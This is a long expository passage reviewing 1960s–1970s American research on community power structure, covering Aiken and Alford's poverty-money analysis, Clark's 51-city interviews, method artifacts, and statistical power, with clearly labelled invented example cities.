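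Gilbert's *Community power structure propositional inventory, tests, and theory* (1972) is a 73-page monograph. A propositional inventory lists a field's claims, each worded so that data could contradict it. "Towns with more absentee ownership have more dispersed power" qualifies because a coder can say what would count against it, while "Industry changes a town's politics" is too vague. The community power literature badly needed testable claims, since writers often used "elite" or "pluralist" without saying what evidence would have led them to choose the other word.

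Testing an inventory of propositions is also likely to produce some false findings by chance. If an analyst tests 100 false propositions, about five will pass at the one-in-twenty level. With 166 communities, a correlation of only about .15 is enough to pass. The analyst can reduce the risk of false findings by setting a stricter threshold or by testing the successful propositions on towns that weren't in the file.

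### Aiken: what towns with dispersed power did

Walton and Gilbert mostly asked which features of a community went with different power structures, while Aiken also asked what those structures led to. He read published studies of decision-making in 31 communities, scored each community on how diffused power was, and compared the scores with the communities' participation in four federal programmes: public housing, urban renewal, the war on poverty, and Model Cities, which paid for improvements in poor neighbourhoods.

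Aiken set out two opposite hypotheses. One was that concentrated power helps a town act, because a few leaders can agree and apply to Washington quickly without persuading a dozen organisations. The other was that dispersed power helps, because a town with many active groups has more people who might notice a programme, want it and apply for it. If the Chamber of Commerce ignores a project, a union, a church or a settlement house can still sponsor it.

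The correlations that Aiken and Alford quote, .16 to .43, favoured the second hypothesis. If both measures follow a bell curve and are unrelated, a town above average in dispersion has a 50% chance of being above average in federal money. That chance rises to about 55% with a correlation of .16 and about 64% with a correlation of .43.

With only 31 towns, even these figures are rough. The usual 95% interval around .43 runs from about .09 to .68, and the one around .16 runs from about −.21 to .49. The correlations for several programmes agree in direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement across independent samples would be. They all use the same 31 power scores, so a few miscoded towns would affect every correlation.

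The amount of federal money a town receives is also an odd measure of whether it can get things done. A group of businessmen in firm control might be able to win a public housing grant but prefer to work on a convention centre. If so, Aiken's correlations show what the people in charge of concentrated towns preferred, not how capable they were. Aiken and Alford considered the related objection that poverty programmes were special, because private groups could apply for them and no local money had to be moved. They answered that a 1967 article by Robert Crain and Donald Rosenthal had linked decentralised power with better performance on fluoridation, school desegregation and Black voter registration. This answer is weak, because earlier in the same paper they cite the article as linking decentralised power with "a tendency toward immobility".

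Amos Hawley's 1963 study of urban renewal had reached the opposite conclusion from Aiken's. Hawley used the share of managers, officials and proprietors in the population rather than town studies, and took a low share to mean that power was concentrated. Cities with a low share had got further with urban renewal. Aiken and Alford accept these figures but dispute that a low share indicates concentrated power. They point out that the low-share cities tended to be older manufacturing cities with mayors and councils, where they would expect many separate centres of power. Aiken's scores at least come from descriptions of actual decisions, which seems better for this question than counting managers.

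Urban renewal raises a problem for Aiken as well. Many town studies used renewal as one of the issues for judging who had power. Dahl did so in New Haven, where Mayor Lee built his coalition largely around redevelopment. A coder might score power in a town as dispersed because dozens of organisations sat on its renewal committee. If the town also received a lot of renewal money, the same project has contributed to both sides of the correlation. The money may even have produced the coalition, because federal funds gave a mayor something to offer unions, builders and universities, which might otherwise have had no reason to sit on the same committee.

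The war on poverty is a better test because it made its first grants in November 1964, after many of the decisions described in the published studies, so the grants can't have shaped those decisions. Something else could still explain both the distribution of power and the grants. A large, old city with many poor residents may have more organised groups and more need for the money, and 31 towns are too few to separate the effects of size, age, poverty and power.

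The table shows how each feature was reported to relate to dispersed power, and which features could be checked with Gilbert's much larger file.

| Feature | Reported relation to dispersed power | Measure listed for Gilbert's file |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Conflicting: no clear relation in Walton's reviews, but larger communities were more dispersed in the 39-community thesis | Population, density and growth |
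| Economic diversification | No clear relation in Walton's reviews | None; the economic variables concern income |
| Absentee ownership | More dispersed in Walton's reviews | None |
| Party competition | More dispersed in Walton's reviews | The party dominating local politics, which is only a partial measure |
| Reformed government | Less dispersed in the 39-community thesis | Type of government and electoral system |

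## 1968 to 1971: the same questions in 51 cities, and a rival account from 676

An analyst who relies on published town studies can't go back and ask who else took part in a decision. The sociologist Terry Nichols Clark avoided this problem by using new interviews about the same issues in every city he studied, and he published his results in the *American Sociological Review* in August 1968. Two months later, in their paper on federal poverty money, Aiken and Alford objected to his reasoning and offered a different theory of why some cities get more done than others.

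### Eight interviews in each city

*Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark, 2008) describes data on 51 American cities in 22 states, with populations from 50,000 to 750,000. Interviewers questioned eight prominent people in each city, including the mayor, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, the president of the largest bank, a leading newspaper editor or publisher, a labour leader, and the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties. The questions covered urban renewal, mayoral elections, air pollution control, race relations, health, education, economic development and anti-poverty programmes. Most of the facts about the cities came from the census, a federal housing department and the *Municipal Year Book*.

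Choosing people by office meant that nobody had to judge beforehand who was important in each city, as Hunter's judges had to do in Atlanta. The eight also included natural opponents, such as the two party chairmen. If both chairmen say the bank blocked a project, that is better evidence than one chairman's word.

But every office on this list belongs to an established organisation. A bank president or a newspaper publisher might not have thought of a tenants' association that had fought a clearance project and lost.

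The sample ran from Boston and San Francisco to Waukegan, Illinois, and Tyler, Texas. It included Atlanta but not New Haven. The lower limit of 50,000 people excluded places like Ypsilanti and Riverview. Clark could therefore test whether power was more dispersed in a city of 500,000 than in one of 60,000, but not whether it became more dispersed as a village grew into a city, where one might expect the biggest change.

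### Scoring an invented city

According to Aiken and Alford, Clark measured decentralisation by the total number of actors (people or organisations) involved in four of the issues and by how much those actors overlapped from one issue to another. The four issues were urban renewal, the election of the mayor, air pollution and the anti-poverty programme. A city with many actors and little overlap counted as decentralised.

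Lowmoor is an invented city of 120,000 people. Its eight informants say who began, backed, opposed and won each issue, and their answers agree well enough to produce this table.

| Issue | Who took part | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | Mayor, bank, Chamber of Commerce, newspaper | Mayor, bank |
| Mayoral election | Mayor, Democratic party, Republican party, newspaper, union council | Mayor, Democratic party |
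| Air pollution | Steel company, Chamber of Commerce, health department | Steel company |
| Anti-poverty programme | Mayor, church federation, civil rights group, union council | Mayor, church federation |

The second column has 16 entries but only 11 different actors, because the mayor appears three times and the newspaper, the Chamber and the union council twice each. The ratio of actors to entries is therefore 0.69. It would be 1 if no actor took part in more than one issue, and 0.25 if the same actors took part in all four.

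The ratio isn't enough by itself, because a city where a different actor handled each issue alone would have a perfect ratio of 1 with only four actors. A simple illustrative score multiplies the number of different actors by the ratio. Lowmoor scores 11 × 0.69, or about 7.6. The city with four lone actors scores 4 × 1 = 4. A city where the same four actors took part in everything scores 4 × 0.25 = 1.

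Lowmoor looks fairly dispersed on this scale, although its mayor won every issue he entered, because the scale counts who took part and not who won. The third column has five different winners among seven entries, so the same formula gives a score of about 3.6. The two scores would be much further apart in a city where dozens of groups took part and lost to the same mayor every time. As Aiken and Alford describe it, Clark's measure counted who took part, so it is safest to read his results as being about how many take part.

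### Reform, spending and an objection

According to Aiken and Alford, Clark found that reformed government was strongly associated with centralised decisions. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a thesis on 39 communities that partly replicated a 1971 version of Clark's work, had the same result.

The age of the cities may partly explain why dispersed power goes with unreformed government, since old cities may have both unreformed governments and many active groups for unrelated reasons. The correlations in Aiken and Alford's 676 cities suggest that age is only a small part of the story. Older cities were more likely to have a mayor and council instead of a manager, but the correlation was .27, and it was .24 for party ballots and .16 for ward elections. Even if a city's age completely determined how dispersed its power was, age alone would produce a correlation of only .27 between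 dispersed power and mayor-council government. A strong relation needs another source, which could be the effect of reform on power or the effect of concentrated power on the chances of reform. Interviews from a single period can't separate these two effects.

Clark also asked how dispersed power affected what a city did. He found that cities with dispersed power spent more, both in their general budgets and on urban renewal. He had expected them to spend less, because their separate groups would find it hard to coordinate.

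The renewal result is partly suspect, like Aiken's correlation with renewal funds, because renewal was also one of the four issues in the score. If Lowmoor's renewal programme grew to bring in a hospital, a university and a group of developers, the city would have 14 different actors and 19 entries. Its score would rise from 7.6 to 10.3 along with its renewal spending, even though nothing had changed on the other three issues. This problem affects the result for general budgets less, though large budgets may also attract groups who want a share.

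Clark allowed that a city with dispersed power could still act if it had "integrative mechanisms", meaning institutions that coordinate its separate groups. He counted reformed government among them. Aiken and Alford object that this is illogical, because the same institutions cannot both lead to centralised decisions and offset the bad effects of decentralised ones.

Reformed government could make dispersed power less common and also less of a handicap where it exists, just as a vaccine makes infection less likely and the infections that still happen milder. Here are 50 invented cities with their spending per head.

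| | Concentrated power | Dispersed power |
|---|---|---|
| Reformed government | 20 cities, $100 each | 5 cities, $95 each |
| Unreformed government | 5 cities, $100 each | 20 cities, $80 each |

Reform and concentrated power correlate at .60 in these cities. Dispersed power costs an unreformed city $20 per head but a reformed one only $5. Clark's two claims about reform are compatible, and both are true here.

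But Clark's argument still doesn't explain his result. In the table, the 25 cities with dispersed power spend an average of $83 and the others spend $100, whereas Clark found that dispersed cities spent more. For the dispersed cities to spend more, the five reformed ones would have to spend over $180 each, nearly twice as much as any others. The figure is so high because few dispersed cities are reformed. If the correlation between reform and concentrated power were only .20, ten dispersed cities would be reformed, and they would still need to spend more than $130 each. Spending that high seems very unlikely, since Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler had reported in 1967 that reformed cities taxed and spent less than unreformed ones.

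So Aiken and Alford's objection fails logically, but they were right that Clark needed another explanation for the higher spending. They proposed the number of organised groups in a city and the history of dealings between them.

### Centres of power and interfaces

Aiken and Alford call a city's ability to bring enough of its groups into action "mobilization", and they explain it with two ideas.

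A centre of power is a coalition of interests or values that is likely to act together on many issues. It might be a corporation, the medical society, the city government, or several neighbourhood groups that work together. They preferred this term to "interest group" partly because a coalition may care about something other than money, such as morality or representation.

An interface is the relationship that two centres build by exchanging things of value, such as money, votes or information. It can outlast the exchange. If a union council and a Chamber of Commerce worked together on a school bond eight years ago and have had little contact since, each still has some idea which issues the other cares about, what it can contribute, and what it will want in return. Much of this knowledge is invisible at any given moment, and some of it goes out of date as officers and members change.

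Aiken and Alford argue that a city with more centres and more interfaces is more likely to carry out a collective decision, because its groups know whom to approach first and which opponents to avoid or win over. They also argue that any one centre is less likely to dominate an issue when there are many.

They illustrate this with two communities that each have ten centres of power, which can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. In Community A, 35 of these pairs have a long-standing interface, while in Community B only 15 do. A new zoning ordinance then comes up that involves four centres in each community.

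Four centres form six pairs. If interfaces are scattered at random, on average about 4.7 of these pairs (6 × 35/45) will already be linked in Community A, and 2 in Community B. The chance that all six are linked is about 20% in A and less than one in a thousand in B. Aiken and Alford say that B could still be better connected on this ordinance, because its few interfaces might happen to link the right four centres, but their theory is about how cities compare over many issues.

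Their second example works less well. Communities C and D both have 20 interfaces, but C has 10 centres and D has 25. Aiken and Alford expect D to be more successful because it has more potential allies outside the immediate dispute. But D's 25 centres can form 300 pairs, so any four of them would have, on average, an interface in only 0.4 of their six pairs, compared with 2.7 in C. Linking 25 centres into one network also takes at least 24 interfaces, so D's centres must fall into at least five clusters that have no history with one another. By Aiken and Alford's own reasoning about past contact, C might do better.

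Many separate centres suggest dispersed power, but many strong interfaces between them could mean either that they bargain as equals or that they have begun to act together. Aiken and Alford recognise that two centres with a strong enough interface would eventually merge into one. Hunter's businessmen, who shared clubs and meals, were so well connected that a fairly small circle could settle most questions. A city could therefore become better at getting things done while its power became more concentrated.

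### Why old, large cities should have more of both

Counting centres and interfaces in hundreds of cities would have been an enormous job, so Aiken and Alford used population as a rough sign of how many centres a city had. They used a city's age, measured by the census year in which it reached 10,000 people, mainly as a sign of how many interfaces had developed.

The familiar argument for size is that larger cities have more groups able to organise. Aiken and Alford give the example of an Irish Catholic, working-class, unionised neighbourhood. The same few thousand residents might support ethnic organisations, a parish, a union local and a neighbourhood association, each of which could become a separate centre of power. They contrast this with a young, small, middle-class suburb, where residents have fewer grievances, there are no factories or downtown merchants to quarrel with homeowners,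 and any divisions have had little time to produce organisations.

The argument for age is that relationships take time to form. Groups in an old city have had more occasions to fight, bargain with and help each other. Older cities also had lower rates of in-migration in the 1950s, so the people who remembered these dealings were more likely to still live there.

Older cities also tended to have larger councils (r = .41). Aiken and Alford treat unreformed government as a further help to interfaces, because a ward councilman can act as a go-between for the groups in his ward, and party labels help groups guess who might be an ally. Older cities had more city employees per head too (.48), and health and housing officials deal with many groups and can put them in touch with each other.

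Older cities were usually bigger, with age and size correlated at .54. Aiken and Alford treated age and size as joint signs of centres and interfaces, and said they would not try to separate centres from interfaces. This overlooks the difference in their C and D example, where a place with many centres and few interfaces may behave quite differently from one with few centres and many interfaces.

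Aiken and Alford never measured power directly, and they say so. Population and age are signs of many centres only if big, old places have them, and even then power might not be dispersed. They say that one of their reasons for expecting better results from a city with many centres assumes that differentiation in a community means fragmentation of power. Walton had tried to test something close to this assumption when he looked for a relation between size and dispersed power, and he found no clear one. A correlation between a city's size and its federal grants can't show whether the assumption is true, because Aiken and Alford relied on it to interpret the correlation.

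Clark had a count of the actors involved in four issues in each of his 51 cities, all of which were large enough to be among the 676. A researcher could have checked this account by looking at whether the older and larger of the 51 had more actors. The 39-community thesis gives some support on size, since it found more dispersed leadership in larger places.

### Poverty money in 676 cities

Aiken and Alford measured mobilization by the federal anti-poverty money a city had obtained per head by June 30, 1966, in the first two years of the programme. They left out the Job Corps, a residential training scheme, because federal officials had largely organised it. Local people had to initiate the remaining programmes. A group of mothers could apply for money for the preschool programme Headstart without knowing that the YMCA was applying for a youth employment project, and neither needed the city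 government's approval.

The average city received $3.62 per head, but amounts ranged from nothing to $48.02. Because a few cities had very large grants, the analysis used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values.

Both predictions held. The later a city had reached 10,000 people, the less money it received (r = −.48), and larger cities received more (r = .37). Age and size together explained about 25% of the variation, but age was much more important. Adding age to size raised the explained variation by 10.9 percentage points, while adding size to age raised it by only 1.9. Controlling for age reduced the correlation for size from .37 to .16.

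Aiken and Alford take this to mean that the quality of the relationships between centres matters more than the number of centres. It could also mean that population is a poor measure of the number of centres, or that age reflects some advantage of old cities other than these relationships. Much of what large cities seemed to gain from their size went along with their age, which matters when judging whether a large population disperses power.

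They then tried four other explanations for the advantage of old, large cities:

- Need. Older and larger cities had more poverty and unemployment and less education. Six measures of these explained 19% of the variation by themselves. Controlling for all six only reduced the correlation for age from −.48 to −.42 and the one for size from .37 to .34.
- Social variety. The share of nonwhite residents had a clear relation to poverty money (.35). The shares of children in private schools and of residents with foreign parents had almost none until the other measures were controlled.
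- Bureaucracy. Cities with more employees per 1,000 residents received more (.33), perhaps because they had officials who knew how to fill in applications.
- Form of government. Reformed cities received slightly less. The correlations were −.12 for having a manager, −.12 for nonpartisan ballots and −.06 for at-large elections.

Northeastern cities were the oldest and averaged $5.67 per head in poverty money, while Far Western cities were the youngest and averaged $2.37. But age was also related to poverty money within each region, with correlations from −.33 in the South to −.61 in the Far West, so region didn't explain the link either.

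Together in one regression, the variables explained 38% of the variation. The measures of government form added almost nothing. This is compatible with Clark's strong result for reform, because he related reform to who took part in decisions, while Aiken and Alford related it to how much federal money arrived. A charter might greatly reduce the number of people involved in city decisions without much affecting whether a church applied for Headstart.

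Age and size explained 4.7 points that none of the other variables could account for. Another 20 points overlapped with the other variables. For example, old cities had more poor residents and received more money, and no calculation can divide the shared part between age and poverty. Aiken and Alford's interpretation therefore rests partly on the 4.7 points, though they also argue from how all the variables relate to one another.

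### What else the age of a city might stand for

Aiken and Alford admit that their measures of need are crude, and that old cities may have been poor or badly housed in ways the census missed, though they doubt this. They also note that new cities had streets, schools and sewers to build, which might have taken up their leaders' time. They can't think of another theoretical explanation for the remaining effect of age and size, but allow that a better one might exist.

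Walton's idea about outside ties suggests an alternative explanation. Interfaces are relationships between groups in the same city, but poverty money came from Washington. An old city might have done well because its welfare agencies had dealt with federal officials since the 1930s and knew how to ask for money. The sociologist Herman Turk studied 130 cities with more than 100,000 people and found that those which got a larger share of their income from other governments were quicker to set up a local anti-poverty agency. Aiken and Alford rightly cite his results as consistent with their own, but the results fit at least as well with the idea that experience with outside funders made the difference.

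If so, poverty money is weak evidence of whether power in a city was concentrated, because a single well-connected mayor's office could have had all the experience.

Hartling (1974), in *Structural Correlates of Community Innovation*, raises a more basic objection to a companion study of urban renewal in 581 cities, in which Aiken and Alford had used age and size in the same way. She writes that age and size may help to determine how differentiated a population is but "do not constitute differentiation, as such". She measured differentiation more directly, by the mix of occupations and of racial and ethnic groups, and compared cities that had applied to the federal Model Cities programme with cities of similar population that had not.

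Applicant cities differed from the others in occupational and ethnic mix only in the smallest group, those with 25,000 to 49,999 people. In cities of 50,000 to 99,999, hardly any of Hartling's measures made a difference. In cities of 100,000 or more, the number of private social agencies and similar signs of local commitment to welfare distinguished the applicants. These results are evidence against a general rule that a more varied population makes a city more active. They are weaker evidence against Aiken and Alford's theory, because a varied population need not be organised, and a count of private social agencies is arguably closer to a count of centres of power than a census measure of occupations. Because Hartling matched cities by population, she also could not test the effect of size itself.

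She also separates three steps that earlier studies had combined: deciding to apply for outside money, getting it, and carrying out the project. Aiken and Alford's measure combines the first two. Some cities that received no poverty money may never have applied, perhaps because nobody there was organised enough. Others may have applied and been turned down in Washington, and those refusals, unlike a failure to apply, don't clearly reflect something about the city.

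## 1968 to 1976: did the research method produce the correlations?

Walton, Gilbert and Aiken took their power scores from town studies by other researchers, some of them sociologists and others political scientists. The two groups tended to work differently. If they would have described the same town differently, its score depends partly on which kind of researcher studied it. A correlation based on such scores could be what Walton called an artifact, a product of the research and not of the towns.

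### The charge

Walton argued that an investigator's discipline influenced his choice of method, which in turn influenced his findings. Aiken supplied figures for this in 1970 from 57 power studies by sociologists and political scientists. *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power* (Dickens, Lacy and colleagues, 1976) reports that he found sociologists strongly inclined to use the reputational method alone, and that using it alone correlated with finding a pyramidal power structure (r = .38). Gilbert reported similar results in 1968.

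A correlation of .38 is larger than it may sound. If half the studies had used only the reputational method and half had found a pyramid, about 69% of the reputational studies would have found one, compared with 31% of the others. Still, the correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation (.38 squared).

A research method can produce a finding by itself. Suppose one group runs a town's hospital, another its schools and a third its downtown, and the three are unconnected. A researcher asks thirty informants to name the ten most powerful people in town. He gets ten names because he asked for ten, and they come from all three groups. Unless he also asks who works with whom, the list looks like an elite. According to Rice, the political scientist Nelson Polsby asked how many "top leaders" a town had and what separated them from the rest, and Wolfinger objected that the method didn't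 establish whether the leaders were allies or enemies.

The decisional method can mislead in the opposite direction. In another invented town, twelve friends who meet every week run everything but divide the work, with four handling the hospital, four the schools and four downtown. A researcher who traces one decision in each area finds twelve names with no overlap and reports that power is dispersed. Rice quotes L. Vaughn Blankenship's summary of this argument, that people who study process instead of structures will naturally find no structure.

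The disciplines also disagreed about what power was. Dickens and colleagues write that most sociologists saw power as potential, a view that went back to Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. Political scientists usually meant power that someone had used. A plant manager in Ypsilanti who could have stopped a project, but never needed to, had power only in Weber's sense.

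Dickens and colleagues suspected that ideology explained all this. They scored members of both disciplines on a scale of pluralist and elitist views, and found that political scientists tended to be pluralists and sociologists elitists. They call this preliminary support, which is fair, because it shows that the disciplines held different opinions but not that those opinions changed what anyone found in a town. By 1976 a sociologist might also have held elitist views because Hunter's work had persuaded him. Some prominent sociologists, including Talcott Parsons, Daniel Bell and Seymour Martin Lipset, leaned towards pluralism.

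### How method could create an effect of size

If the choice of method affects findings about power, it can create a false correlation with a feature of the town only when that choice is related to the feature. In the case of size, researchers would have to have used one method more often in large cities and the other more often in small towns. If they chose methods without regard to size, the errors would fall on large and small places alike, adding noise that makes a real correlation harder to see.

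This could easily have happened. Domhoff mentions that some political scientists who doubted Hunter traced decisions in cities near their own universities, and small mill towns rarely have universities.

In an invented sample of 80 places, size has no effect on how power is distributed. Researchers using the decisional method find dispersed power 70% of the time, and those using the reputational method find it 30% of the time, regardless of the place.

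| | Large cities with dispersed power | Small towns with dispersed power |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional studies | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Reputational studies | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All studies | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The correlation between city size and dispersed power (.20) falls to zero once the analyst controls for research method, because it equals the correlation between size and method (.50) multiplied by the correlation between method and finding (.40). Someone who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that large cities disperse power.

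The same arithmetic can make a method seem to bias the findings when it doesn't. Suppose instead that 70% of large cities and 30% of small towns have dispersed power, that both methods always get the answer right, and that the same researchers study the same places as before. Decisional studies then find dispersed power in 24 of 40 places and reputational studies in 16 of 40, so Walton's chain seems to hold even though every finding is correct.

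So neither a raw correlation between method and finding, like Aiken's .38, nor one between size and finding can settle the matter. An analyst has to compare places of different sizes studied by the same method, and places of the same size studied by different methods. That requires enough places of each kind. When James Curtis and John Petras extended Walton's argument in 1970, the literature contained just over eighty systematic attempts to describe the overall power structure of a particular community. Splitting eighty studies by discipline, method and size, with two categories for each, gives eight groups averaging ten studies each. Some groups, such as small towns that political scientists had studied by reputation alone, would probably have had only one or two.

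### Replies to the charge

Clark disagreed with Walton. In 1968 he published an article on discipline, method and community structure with Kornblum, Bloom and Tobias. Dickens and colleagues cite him that year for the view that neither discipline nor method was related to the findings of power studies.

Part of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Suppose discipline correlates .40 with method, method correlates .38 with finding, and discipline affects the finding only through method. Discipline and finding would then correlate at .40 × .38, or about .15. A correlation that small needs about 170 studies to pass the usual significance test, so an analyst with fewer could easily find no relation between discipline and finding even if Walton was right about both links. The claim that method made no difference is harder to reconcile with Aiken's figure, unless the towns really differed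 as in the second invented case.

Clark's own research avoided much of the problem because he asked the same kinds of informants about the same issues in all 51 cities. If the method was the same in Boston and Waukegan, it can't explain a difference between them. Clark was also an exception to Walton's chain, because he was a sociologist who asked about decisions.

A single method can still work better in some places than in others. The people Clark interviewed in Waukegan might have known nearly everyone who took part in a fight over air pollution, while those in Boston might have remembered only the biggest organisations. Answers from large cities would then understate the number of actors, and Clark would have found a weaker effect of city size than the real one.

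The most direct check is to use more than one method in the same town. Blankenship did this in two small communities in New York State and found considerable overlap between the people with a reputation for power and those who took part in decisions. According to the page *power structure research* on Domhoff's Who Rules America? website, a 1963 study of Dallas by Thometz reached the same conclusion using the reputational, decisional and positional methods, the last of which identifies leaders by the formal posts they hold. Jennings's check on Hunter's list in Atlanta is another example.

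Blankenship's result is less impressive than the one from Dallas. In a small place the same people may sit on every board, so any method would identify them. Dallas and Atlanta were large cities, where the methods could more easily have given different results.

The pluralists replied that southern cities, particularly Atlanta and Dallas, were unique, and they kept returning to New Haven. This reply weakened the claim that Hunter's method had produced his findings. If power really was concentrated in Dallas and Atlanta and dispersed in New Haven, then the towns differed, and it was worth asking which features made them differ.

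William Gamson also defended the reputational method, after studying 54 New England communities. According to Rice, Gamson held that a reputation for power is itself a resource, because it makes persuading others easier. A study of reputations would then measure a real source of power, even if it didn't measure who won. But it would measure only one source, and a coder who treated reputational and decisional scores as the same variable would be combining different measures.

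### Can anyone code a town study reliably?

All of these arguments assume that a coder can tell what a town study found. In a 1974 *Social Forces* article, Michael Nelson questioned the validity of secondary analyses of community power studies. A code is valid if it measures what the analyst thinks it does. For example, the code "pyramidal" should identify towns where a few people decided most things.

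There is good reason to worry that the research method produced the correlations. Rice and Domhoff read Jennings's book on Atlanta so differently that two coders who shared their readings could score the city at opposite ends of the scale, even if neither misread a sentence.

Random coding errors weaken correlations. Suppose that real differences between towns account for 60% of the variation in a file's power scores and 90% of the variation in its diversification scores, and that the rest is random error. The expected correlation is then the true correlation multiplied by the square root of .60 × .90, or about .73, so a true correlation of .40 would appear as about .29. Errors like these could partly explain why Walton found no relation between power and economic diversity.

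Errors can also follow a pattern, and then they can create a correlation. Suppose a coder has 30 reputational studies and 30 decisional ones. In each group, 20 studies are clear, and half of those describe a pyramid. The other ten are ambiguous. A coder who knows that reputational studies usually find elites might score all ten ambiguous reputational studies as pyramids and none of the ambiguous decisional ones. The coded data would then show pyramids in 20 of the 30 reputational studies and 10 of the 30 decisional ones, a correlation of .33, although the clear studies show no relation between method and finding.

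That is close to Aiken's .38, but there is no evidence that his coding had this bias. An analyst could guard against it by having one person code the method and another, who hadn't seen the methods chapter, code who prevailed on each issue. The second coder could probably still guess the method, since decisional studies are full of votes and committees and reputational studies are full of lists of names.

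### How large a correlation has to be

Even if coders made no errors, the samples would still be small. Researchers call a correlation significant at the 5% level if it passes the one-in-twenty test. The smallest correlation that passes is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of towns and t is a number that depends slightly on n and is close to 2 for samples of this size. For Clark's 51 cities, t is 2.01, so r must be at least 2.01 / √(4.04 + 49), or about .28.

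The table also shows how strong a relation would have to be in the whole country for a study of each size to have an 80% chance of finding it.

| Towns in the sample | Smallest r that is significant | True r with an 80% chance of being found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | .36 | .49 |
| 39 | .32 | .44 |
| 51 | .28 | .38 |
| 55 | .27 | .37 |
| 166 | .15 | .22 |
| 676 | .08 | .11 |

With 31 communities, Aiken had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value was at least about .49, which is higher than any correlation he reported for federal programmes. Walton, with 55 communities, needed a true correlation of about .37 for the same chance.

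Aiken's correlation between the reputational method and pyramids came from 57 studies and is comfortably above the threshold of about .26 for statistical significance in a sample that size. But its plausible range is wide, from about .13 to .58, so the choice of method may have had a fairly small or a very large influence on what researchers found.

In a sample of several hundred cities, the test has the opposite weakness, because even a very weak relation can be significant. Aiken and Alford found that having a city manager correlated −.12 with poverty money in 676 cities, which is significant but accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation. Clark would have had about a 13% chance of getting a significant result for a relation of that strength in his 51 cities. Someone who compared the two studies by counting significant results might therefore think they disagreed even if they had measured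 the same thing.

### Lyon's 39 communities

Replication guards against chance findings better than a threshold does, since a relation that appeared by chance in one set of towns is unlikely to appear again in another. Larry Lyon attempted a replication in his 1972 thesis, *Community structure and leadership structure*. He compared a 1971 analysis by Clark with a 1972 analysis by Michael Grimes, Charles Bonjean and Robert Lineberry, and repeated parts of both on 39 communities using the original statistical procedures.

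The main findings of both held up. Leadership was more dispersed in larger communities and less dispersed in more reformed ones. Lyon's best predictor was Lineberry and Fowler's index of reform, while demographic features in general predicted leadership poorly.

A correlation across 39 communities must be at least .32 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If Lyon used that level, size went along with at least 10% of the variation in leadership, though the true figure could well be lower. If size and dispersion really correlate at .25 across American communities, only about a third of samples of 39 would produce a significant result, and all of those would overstate the relation because they must reach .32. Lyon's result would then be a little lucky and Walton's unsurprising, which may be why the two seem to contradict each other on size.

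Long lists of features also account for more variation by chance when the sample is small. Eight meaningless features in a regression on 39 towns will account for, on average, 8/38, or 21%, of the variation in leadership, compared with about 1% in 676 cities. A set of census measures therefore has to account for much more than 21% to be a credible explanation of leadership in 39 towns, and Lyon's disappointment with them seems justified.

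It is less certain that reform predicted dispersed leadership better than size did. Suppose, using invented figures, that reform correlated −.50 with dispersed leadership, size correlated .35, and reform and size were unrelated to each other. If the two were in fact equally strong predictors, chance would still produce a gap that large in a sample of 39 about 45% of the time. The direction of the relation with reform is more certain than reform's rank as a predictor, because Clark had also found that reformed cities had more centralised decisions.

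This agreement doesn't rule out an artifact that both analyses shared. Clark counted the actors who took part in four issues, including the election of the mayor. In the invented city of Lowmoor, the Democratic and Republican parties took part only in the mayoral election. If Lowmoor adopted nonpartisan ballots and the two parties withdrew, its count would fall from 11 different actors and 16 entries to 9 and 14. Its score would fall from 7.6 to 5.8, though the same people still decided about renewal, pollution and poverty programmes.

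Some of that fall would be real, since two organisations would have stopped taking part in choosing the mayor. But the lower score would make power look more concentrated across the city's affairs when only one issue had changed. An analyst could check by recalculating the scores without the election. If reform still went with fewer actors on the other three issues, the overlap between the two measures would no longer be a good explanation for the correlation.

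### More than one kind of dispersed leadership

Lyon joined Grimes, Bonjean and Lineberry in 1976 for an article that related community structure to leadership and treated leadership as having several dimensions. A single scale from concentrated to dispersed assumes that everything about leadership changes together. Bonjean and David Olson had suggested in 1964 that researchers should look at four things separately:

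- Legitimacy: whether the leaders hold public office.
- Visibility: whether the public knows who they are.
- Scope: how many kinds of issue each leader influences.
- Cohesiveness: how closely the leaders work together.

Atlanta and New Haven show why one scale loses information. Hunter's businessmen in Atlanta worked closely together and influenced a wide range of issues, but they settled matters in private and mostly didn't hold office. Mayor Lee of New Haven also had a coalition and influenced a wide range of issues, but he was an elected official whom everyone in the city could recognise and vote against. The two cities are fairly similar in scope and cohesiveness and differ mostly in legitimacy and visibility. A coder who had to give each city one number would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, which of the four dimensions mattered most.

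The five features might also act on different dimensions. In Ypsilanti, outside ownership went with a split between those who ran the largest firms and those who held public positions. That split concerns legitimacy and is little evidence of whether the remaining leaders worked as a group. Population is more obviously related to scope, the range of issues one person influences, because running a large organisation in a big city leaves less time for everything else. A city manager is a public official, so reform could increase both legitimacy and scope.

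These effects can cancel out. Suppose reform raises a community's legitimacy score by 10 points but lowers its score for narrow, specialised influence by 10, because its top leaders gain wider scope. A researcher who averaged the two scores would report that reform had no effect on leadership. Averaging could hide an effect of size or ownership in the same way, so a feature with no clear relation to a single power score may still influence who leads and how.

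Analyzing each dimension separately requires more tests, however. Five features and four dimensions make 20 correlations. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level. Testing each correlation at the 0.25% level lowers this chance to about 5%. It also raises the smallest significant correlation from .28 to about .41 with 51 cities, and from .32 to about .47 with 39 communities.

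## From 1967 to now: party competition and reformed city government

Lyon's best predictor of leadership in his 39 communities was an index of reformed government that he took from Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler. They had built it to study whether a city's form of government affected its taxes and spending, and their answer started a long argument about whether reform had made city governments less responsive to residents.

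### Budgets that fit the population

Lineberry and Fowler (1967), in *Reformism and Public Policies in American Cities*, randomly sampled 200 of the 309 American cities with at least 50,000 people in 1960. They used the usual definition of a reformed city, except that they counted a commission (a small elected board that runs the city jointly) as well as a manager. They also collected each city's tax and spending levels and facts about its residents, mostly from a Census Bureau handbook.

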